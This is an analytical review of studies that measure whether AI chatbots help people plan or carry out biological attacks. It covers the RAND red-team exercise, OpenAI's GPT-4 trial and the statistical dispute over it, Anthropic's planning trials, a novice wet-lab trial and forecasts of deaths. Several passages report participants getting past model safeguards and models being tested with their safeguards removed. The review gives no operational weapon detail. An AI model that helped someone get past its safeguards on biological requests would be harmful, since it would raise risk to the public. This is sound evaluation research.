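The data are therefore compatible with the models making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to about 0.8 points better. The study is fairly good evidence against a very large average benefit, such as 2 or 3 points on the 9-point scale, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

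A benefit of 0.8 points would raise the average plan from about 3.5 to 4.3. Such a plan would still have multiple flaws and fall well short of satisfactory. But policymakers have more reason to worry about the occasional good plan than about the average one, and a model might help a few capable teams much more than the rest.

The interval is approximate partly because it treats the 12 plans as unrelated, although some scenarios were harder than others. Comparing the cells within each scenario gives an interval of about −1.4 to +1.0. The uncertainty is greater for a single model. For LLM A, the published scores imply an interval of about −1.8 to +2.0, so the study provides very little evidence about whether that chatbot helped.

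Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and write that it could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which matches the margin calculated above. An observed difference of that size would have been statistically significant, but if the models truly raised scores by 1.0 point, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. The true benefit would have to be about 1.4 points for that chance to reach four in five.

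They also estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large, which seems too low. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many cells would reduce it from 0.45 to about 0.14, and a difference of 0.22 would still not be significant. Reaching significance would take about 16 times as many cells, or nearly 200. A study of that size would hardly be worth the cost, because a difference of 0.22 points probably has little practical importance. Testing whether the models give a benefit of half a point or a full point would be more useful and much cheaper.

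The number of plans matters more than the number of participants. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists the study's sample size as 45, the number of participants, but nine of them were in the extra cells and the other 36 produced only 12 plans between them. Gupta and colleagues likewise report the p-value of 0.64 next to a total of 15 cells, although it comes from only the 12 red cells.

Larger studies can have the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was the largest hands-on laboratory trial of its type, but fewer participants than expected completed the tasks. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on its core tasks, for example from a 10% success rate to about 18%. Its chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds was only 73%.

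### How far the result reaches

RAND described the outcome with varying confidence. In the abstract of the final report, as given in its catalogue entry, RAND wrote that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This is close to what the data show, although the study measured the quality of plans rather than risk. RAND went considerably further in the newsletter of 25 January 2024, stating that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

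The final report's key findings place attack planning beyond the models' "capability frontier", but according to its conclusion the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The second statement is better supported. The low scores show that these teams found the task difficult with or without a chatbot, but low scores alone cannot show whether a chatbot helped a little. RAND's press release said that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the results of a study that looked only at planning. The study did not test, for example, whether a chatbot can help someone at a lab bench when an experiment fails.

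The result applies to two chatbots available in the summer of 2023. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far attack planning lay beyond these models' abilities, so the next generation might have been close to providing useful help or far from it. They also withheld the models' names to avoid giving misleading impressions of particular products. As a result, nobody outside the study can compare the tested models with later ones. Gupta and colleagues write that the study assessed GPT-4, but the final report does not name either model.

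In 2025, RAND's Expert Insights series published a very different assessment of newer systems, a paper by Brent and McKelvey whose title says that contemporary models increase the risk of biological weapons. The two publications don't contradict each other because they concern different models and use different kinds of evidence.

Both chatbots also had their safeguards in place, and the study included no fine-tuned models or models without guardrails. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the RAND report argued that the result was therefore more relevant to models that companies offer through an API than to open-weight ones, whose safeguards users can remove. This is a serious limitation for the debate about releasing weights, because LLM A's refusals may have been the main reason it helped so little, in which case an unrestricted version could have helped more.

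Some evidence suggests that refusals were not the whole explanation. At least one cell got past LLM B's safeguards easily, and its plan still scored below the internet-only plan in the same scenario. The black cell, whose members were experts at defeating safeguards, got its best material elsewhere. This suggests that limited knowledge and frequent errors also held back the models of 2023. Only a test of the same model with and without safeguards could show how much each factor mattered. Such a test may require a developer's cooperation, and Walsh pointed out that funding a non-profit such as RAND does not by itself give its researchers access to unreleased or modified models.

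For future studies, Mouton and colleagues recommended using more cells with more similar skills and scoring plans in finer detail. They also wanted to give every cell the same background information at the start, because cells had interpreted their goals differently and some had pursued easier ones.

A later trial by Gupta and colleagues addressed several of these problems. Some participants planned an attack without a model on the first day and revised their plan with one on the second, so the researchers could compare each person's two plans rather than compare teams of different ability. Experts scored each stage of the plan separately, without knowing which group had written it. These methods remove much of the variation that affected RAND's study, but no group revised its plan without a model, so the extra time could explain some of any improvement on the second day. The trial also compared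 people who used a model from the start with people who had only a search engine, which avoids this problem.

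## OpenAI's GPT-4 study and the dispute over its statistics

OpenAI published a larger controlled study on 31 January 2024, six days after RAND announced its null result. The 100 participants worked alone, so OpenAI could compare 100 sets of answers, whereas RAND had only 12 plans in its main experiment. OpenAI also reported no statistically significant difference between people with and without a chatbot. But this time those with a chatbot scored higher on average, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have made one of the differences significant.

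### Five tasks, with and without GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university-level biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, then its most powerful model. Participants had five supervised hours to complete five research tasks in random order, and typically needed about three hours.

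The tasks covered five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped design RAND's study, wrote the tasks. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody would come away with a complete plan. Control group participants faced disqualification if they used any generative AI, including the AI answers built into search engines.

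A Gryphon expert scored the answers against a prepared rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI checked them with an automated grader. The human graders did not see whether a participant had used GPT-4. They might sometimes have guessed who had used it, since OpenAI found that answers written with the model tended to be longer.

Only the experts received a research version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. The students had the standard model, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its safeguards. The study therefore can't show whether a larger gain among the experts came from their knowledge of biology or from their less restricted model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a later and better design, in which OpenAI randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, the standard model or an unrestricted one.

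The experts' results are more relevant to the debate about open weights because the experts used an unrestricted GPT-4, which resembles a downloaded model whose safeguards someone has removed. RAND had not tested such a model. OpenAI had turned off web browsing and data analysis for security reasons, so the unrestricted GPT-4 still lacked some abilities that a determined user might add.

### Higher scores for the experts

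OpenAI scored accuracy, meaning whether an answer included all the key steps, on a 10-point scale. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. For completeness, meaning whether an answer included the details needed to carry out those steps, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

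The completeness result is harder to interpret because language models write long, detailed answers, while people searching the web often don't write down everything they find. GPT-4 may therefore have changed how much participants recorded more than how much they learned.

Participants with GPT-4 were no more inventive and did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model saved time, a possible benefit that RAND's study could not measure. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average.

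GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy on magnification and formulation to that of experts who had only the internet, but OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from comparing students with experts. The students had a median age of 25 and were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected.

An average gain can hide whether many poor answers became slightly better or a few good ones became nearly usable, which is the distinction that matters most. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy on each task. OpenAI itself chose 8 as the threshold for concern, and noted that strictly only a 10 indicated success.

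More people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 on almost every task, and among the experts on all five. None of the differences was significant under Barnard's exact test, which suits small counts. OpenAI also added up each expert's high scores across the five tasks and called the effect "moderately large", but the difference was still not significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were uninformative because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation.

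### Fifty comparisons and a stricter threshold

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests to check whether the average scores of the group with GPT-4 were higher by more than chance would easily explain. It ran a separate test for each combination of measure, task and cohort. It doesn't state the total, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests.

Running so many tests makes a false alarm likely. If GPT-4 made no difference at all, a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still find a significant benefit one time in 20. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, notes that with 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 64%. With 50 it would be:

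1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001

This stricter threshold limits the chance of any false alarm among the 50 tests to at most 5%, but it also makes real effects much harder to detect. *Etymologia* (2015), a short note on the origin of the method, records the criticism that the method is too conservative, particularly with many tests.

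That criticism applies strongly here. Suppose GPT-4 really raised scores on one task by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With 25 people in each group, a test would have about a 54% chance of detecting the improvement at the 0.05 threshold, but only about an 8% chance at 0.001.

OpenAI wrote in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote gives no p-value and does not specify whether the difference is for experts, students or all participants together.

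The footnote is very unlikely to refer to the students alone. With 25 people in each group, their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if the students' average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, which would be very little variation on a 10-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9. OpenAI released data from the study, so outsiders do not have to rely on the footnote.

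The right threshold depends on the question:

| Question | Tests | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-4 raise total accuracy across all participants? | 1 | 0.05 |
| Did it raise total accuracy in either cohort? | 2 | 0.025 |
| Did it improve the overall result on any of the five measures in either cohort? | 10 | 0.005 |
| Did it improve any measure on any task in either cohort? | 50 | 0.001 |

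OpenAI's main analysis answers the last of these questions, although most readers probably wanted an answer to one of the first two.

### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in an essay that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He considered the Bonferroni correction a mistake because OpenAI had an obvious question from the start: whether a language model makes people more accurate. The correction guards against researchers trying many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and then reporting the one that happens to look interesting. Marcus thought the company had made a significant result look insignificant, probably by accident.

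Some statistical writing supports Marcus. Perneger objects that the correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that researchers need a correction for a joint claim, such as that at least one of several effects is real, but not for a claim about a single hypothesis, even if they tested others in the same study. By this standard, 0.001 was the wrong threshold for deciding whether GPT-4 raised accuracy overall.

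This does not fully establish the result in the footnote, because OpenAI does not report having chosen total accuracy as its main measure before it saw the data. If it could equally have emphasised completeness or speed, some correction is still appropriate. Accuracy was the natural choice, so this is a modest worry, but without the p-value readers can't tell whether the result would remain significant after even a correction for two tests. Marcus proposed the best remedy, which was to repeat the study with more experts and a single test registered in advance.

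Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor the test it used. He was right about the p-value for total accuracy, but OpenAI's appendix does name the tests.

Two of his other statistical arguments are weaker. Among the experts, the number scoring at least 8 was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks. Marcus compared this to five coin flips that all come up tails, which has a probability of:

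(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent in the way coin flips are. If the random assignment happened to put more of the ablest biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task even if the model were useless. The chance of all five differences favouring GPT-4 if the model had no effect depends on how closely people's results on different tasks were related. For a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, it would be about 1 in 6. The pattern is mildly suggestive but not statistically significant on its own.

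Marcus also highlighted the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He said this made experts with GPT-4 four times more likely to succeed. Fisher's exact test, another standard method for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in GPT-4's favor would therefore occur by chance in about one trial in six. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points worse with GPT-4 to 31 points better. The four-to-one ratio also depends heavily on the one success in the control group, and would have been two to one if one more person there had reached the threshold.

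Marcus's stronger argument was that a study this small cannot prove the absence of an effect. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, yet its headline finding was that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". The data do not support the upper limit implied by "at most". If the footnote refers to the experts and their result only just reached significance, the 95% interval for their gain in accuracy would run from about −0.2 to +1.9 points, so the true gain could have been twice the observed one.

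Nobody knows how dangerous a gain of that size would be. Marcus thought 0.88 points was "a lot", while OpenAI said it was uncertain whether the increases were meaningful. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express such results as a ratio, dividing the performance of people who have a model by that of people who don't. The ratio is 1.15 for OpenAI's study and 0.94 for RAND's, and neither is statistically significant. A ratio makes different studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether 15% better answers would make an attack 15% more likely to succeed, ten times more likely, or no more likely.

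### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI had acknowledged part of this criticism before Marcus made it, warning that a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. It described the study as an attempt to build a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution and further testing. If the tripwire misses a danger, people may release or keep selling a dangerous model, whereas a false alarm requires the company to run another study.

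This argument is hard to reconcile with a correction that makes missed effects more likely. OpenAI could have given the corrected and uncorrected results equal prominence, but it reported the uncorrected result for total accuracy only in a footnote.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing both sets of p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and warn that strict corrections "can hide real risks". They would also replace statements of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. A small study would usually fail one, so researchers could not present its lack of data as evidence of safety.

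Choosing that limit for an equivalence test is difficult. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning studies to detect a fivefold improvement. OpenAI's scale stops at 10, so a fivefold improvement would be possible only if the control group averaged 2 points or less. Gupta and colleagues argue that even controlled studies are hard to interpret unless researchers specify in advance the threshold they are testing. OpenAI also called for research into how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous, and expected the answer to change as laboratory technology becomes easier to obtain.

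A tripwire still needs some statistical threshold. If GPT-4 were useless, the group using it would still score higher about half the time by chance, and developers would learn little about which models need more testing from a tripwire that went off that often.

### Walsh's assessment

Walsh wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should treat the RAND and OpenAI reports "less as definitive insights and more as opportunities to shape future research". He reported the dispute over the correction without endorsing either side. He also wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI concedes this in a footnote only for total accuracy.

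Walsh thought that OpenAI might have overstated its finding by describing an uplift in the accuracy of "biological threat creation", since participants only looked for information. Marcus thought the company had understated the risk. They may both be right, because the study could have missed a real improvement in people's answers that might still make little difference in a laboratory.

Walsh also questioned the scoring. A participant who missed an early step received no points for the more advanced steps that depended on it, so someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about as low as someone who knew nothing. This makes sense for judging whether a plan would work, but it is less useful for measuring what a chatbot contributes, because GPT-4 could have supplied every later step correctly without raising the score, or raised it a great deal by correcting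 one early error. Walsh suggested that researchers also examine which steps people miss, and why.

His doubts about whether the results apply more widely are partly mistaken. He wrote that OpenAI used only one threat scenario, but OpenAI says that each of its five tasks concerned a different agent and process. His concern is still reasonable, because each stage had only one task. If the formulation task happened to suit GPT-4 unusually well, for example, the study had no other formulation task to reveal this.

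### Reassurance and warning from the same numbers

OpenAI's own account supported both readings. OpenAI reported that none of its main results were statistically significant, but interpreted them as indicating that unrestricted GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also found that step-by-step methods were already easier to find online than it had expected. This makes a chatbot seem less necessary to an attacker, but it is not reassuring about biological risk in general.

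Much of the coverage was reassuring. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* reported the "at most" finding in its first sentence, and Quartz went further, writing that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called the study a "welcome antidote" to the anxiety spread by "AI alarmists". It correctly reported that the gains were not statistically significant, but treated this as evidence that GPT-4 was no more useful than a web search.

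Bloomberg also wrote, incorrectly, that everyone in the GPT-4 group had the unrestricted version. The mistake makes the study look more reassuring than it was, because readers would take the students' small gain as a measure of what novices can do with a model that never refuses, which the study did not test.

Other outlets were more sceptical. Gizmodo mocked the company's assurances in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon*, and DailyAI put the possible danger in its headline, *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024). Anders (2024) called the result "good news, sort of" in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* and presented both readings.

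Some sceptical coverage also contained errors. The blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quoted a report that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy. The quoted passage omits that the advantage is significant only without a correction, and the footnote does not say that it applies to all participants.

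*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* lists the study as a null result, which matches OpenAI's main analysis, but its table omits the dispute over the correction.

Marcus added that even a truly reassuring result for GPT-4 would be no evidence about GPT-5. By June 2025, OpenAI was warning that its next generation of models could significantly increase the risk of biological weapons development, especially by people with little or no scientific training (Fortune, 2025).

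## Whether stronger models have since shown an effect

Gopal and colleagues based their argument on future models, and Anthropic forecast in July 2023 that biological misuse might become a serious risk within two to three years, a period that has now passed. Since 2024, researchers have tested newer models with written questions, planning exercises, biology problems that novices solve at a computer, and hands-on wet-lab work. The newer models do far better on written tests than those of 2023, but the one large laboratory trial did not find that they helped novices finish the lab work.

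### Expert-level scores on a virology test

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Its 279 questions, 172 of which include images, cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results on part of the test. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack.

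The scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model or person must select every true one and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 16:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 ≈ 6%

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with web access. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI, a research group, found that across public biology tests, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 and now clearly outscore them.

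This bears out part of the 2023 forecast by Gopal and colleagues, who expected later models to make fewer factual errors. It also surprised some of the people who wrote the test, which was designed to probe hands-on knowledge they thought a model could not pick up from text. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience, in which case some of what looked like practical skill was information.

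### Better plans that would still fail

Anthropic has published the most detailed planning trials. It compares its models with the internet because it considers the internet the easiest alternative for an attacker.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric.

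| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

This effect is much larger than any RAND or OpenAI had reported a year earlier. The groups were tiny, but chance is not a very likely explanation for the Opus 4 result. The gap of 38 points is about twice its standard error even if the ±13 points are standard errors, the least favourable of the usual meanings. All the participants still made critical mistakes.

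Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower limit, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. No model could have reached the upper limit, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The ratio also depends heavily on the scores of a few control participants. If they had averaged 20%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given a ratio of 3.15, which is above the lower limit.

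In April 2026, Anthropic described a harder trial for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two fatal mistakes. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 mistakes.

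If one fatal mistake is enough to make a plan fail, a plan with four is no more likely to work than one with seven. The reduction still matters because a competent person could find and correct four mistakes more easily, but the trial did not test whether anyone could. Results from small groups are also erratic. An earlier group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal mistakes, fewer than the group with its successor, although the earlier group had four days to complete its 16 hours and the later groups had three.

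Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes over five attempts, so the biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do without them. In a separate exercise, Anthropic asked similar biologists to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones.

Experts' opinions of the newest models are similar. The biologists who tried to misuse Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, a score that means the model would save an expert meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist.

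Anthropic also asked five teams to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease with the model's help. Graders could not reliably tell the three teams of general biologists from the two that included plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show how much the model helped.

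Much of this evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic but for none of the other six companies it covered.

### Novices at a computer

The largest effects come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between several leading models and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours allowed for some.

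The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group, so it is a little larger than the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, about what guessing would achieve on the shortest questions. With models, they scored 27.7%, which is higher than the expert average. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas the researchers gave novices "ample time", so these results do not show that a novice with a chatbot is as capable as a virologist. The models usually scored higher alone than novices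 did using them.

The one exception to the general pattern was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given everyone the paper on which the task was based, and they think this made it a test of reading rather than of finding information. If they are right, models help most when the right document is hard to find. The result is not very reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

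The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting round safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards failed, because participants may not have mentioned refusals, and a test that excludes explicitly hazardous material contains less for a model to refuse.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that comes closest to testing whether stronger models make a difference in practice. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use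 only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives these results:

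| Outcome | With models | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks as people without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The published counts imply that models could have lowered the success rate by as much as about 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 7. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic benefit from these models within eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

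Most secondary outcomes were better in the group with models, which had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The significant result among regular attenders deserves some caution because it was one of several comparisons. Attendance also came after the random assignment, so the two groups of attenders may have differed in other ways.

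The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. I think this pattern most likely reflects a small real benefit, but few people in either group reached the end, and the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the data and finding the main analysis uninformative.

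### Why a model can pass the test and its user still fail

In a written test, an expert writes the precise question put to the model, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Anthropic similarly found in 2026 that knowledgeable users tended to catch Mythos 5.1's errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

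Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to find them less useful, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. People may also not have learned to use the models well yet, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image.

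The trial gives mixed evidence on whether lack of information is the obstacle. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells, a task that specialists had expected to be hard without a mentor. This supports the view that the importance of tacit knowledge is overrated. Most people failed the DNA task, but partly because the models supplied false information, and a more accurate model could remove that difficulty without anyone's manual skills improving. The researchers also provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some tasks, so real attackers would face obstacles that the participants did not.

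In 2025, Brent and McKelvey disagreed with the sceptics, arguing that three models from 2024, one of them open-weight, could already guide a user accurately through recovering a known virus. They assessed the models' written guidance but did not compare people who followed it with people who had only the internet. The Active Site trial made that comparison with newer models and found much less of an effect than their paper's title suggests, at least for novices. It provides little evidence on their other concern, that models could help people who already have some skill.

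Sceptics doubt that a lack of knowledge prevents attacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that, as of late 2024, a US national commission on biotechnology saw no meaningful increase in risk beyond existing information sources. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. That rarity is a good reason to expect few attempts, but it is less reassuring if models give the same skills to a much larger and more varied group.

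### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic and OpenAI acted before this dispute was settled. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. The protections include classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

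Anthropic's policy requires the higher level unless it can show that a model is well short of the danger threshold, which is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. After the planning trial and other tests, Anthropic could no longer show this for Opus 4. It also wanted to practise running the protections before they became essential, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring.

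Whether a company can rule out danger depends on its tests as well as on the model. If its trials are small and every new model can answer its written questions, it might be unable to clear even a fairly harmless model. The decision is therefore evidence that Anthropic was uncertain about Opus 4, not that it found the model dangerous.

In June 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict misuse, but it said the stakes justified acting early. The next month, as a precaution, it applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks online, although it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026, OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology.

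Luca Righetti, one of two senior authors on the Active Site trial, defends this order of events in the METR article. Classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that started only after a trial revealed a danger would have nothing ready to deploy. Using them early also lets a company reduce how many legitimate scientific questions its models refuse.

### From capability to expected deaths

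Even a precise measurement of uplift would not show how many people might die. Righetti's 2025 report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to bridge this gap for epidemics caused by an individual or very small group. Its estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which assumes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza, comes from a calculation with four stages:

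1. **Count the people who could do it.** Righetti estimates how many people could make a virus without being stopped. The number rises from 89,000 to 981,000.
2. **Estimate how many would try.** The assumed annual rate today runs from 0.3 per million for biologists with laboratory PhDs to 0.01 per million for people without a science degree.
3. **Estimate how many attacks would spread.** About 20% become epidemics.
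4. **Estimate the deaths.** An epidemic kills about 2.5 million people.

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The published figures do not multiply exactly (1% of 2.5 million is 25,000), perhaps because Righetti ran simulations that drew each quantity from a range.

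Those ranges are very wide. The 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five skilled forecasters) gave a somewhat lower median of 8,000. The least certain input is probably the share of people who would try, since there are so few historical cases. Righetti also assumes that AI would double this share among people without a biology PhD, which no uplift trial has tested.

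The report is most useful as a standard, set in advance, for what result would be alarming. The models of mid-2025 seem to fall short of that standard. The Active Site trial found no increase in completed work, and the upper end of its interval was an increase of only about 7 percentage points, on tasks easier than making an influenza virus.

### How forecasters responded

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the Active Site results. The overall median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

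Before learning the results, the median respondent put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Such an outbreak could be an accident or an attack, and had to cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They treated the trial as relevant but far from decisive. If a repeat found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

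An earlier survey by the same institute shows how hard it is to estimate risk from test scores. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts' higher estimate of 1.5% a year assumed, among other things, that models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to surpass people on that test until after 2030, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, but it had already done so. The later panel's much lower estimates suggest that passing the test alone did not persuade experts that the risk had risen fivefold, although the two surveys had different participants and questions.

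The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that experts in the earlier survey expected the risk to return almost to its starting level if governments required closed weights and strong safeguards for the most capable models, along with screening of synthetic DNA orders. Because the forecast combined these measures, it does not show how much closed weights would contribute.

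### The age of the models tested

The Active Site trial began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Participants got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The laboratory evidence therefore covers almost entirely models that are about a year and a half old as of December 2026. The Scale AI and SecureBio study used models of the same generation.

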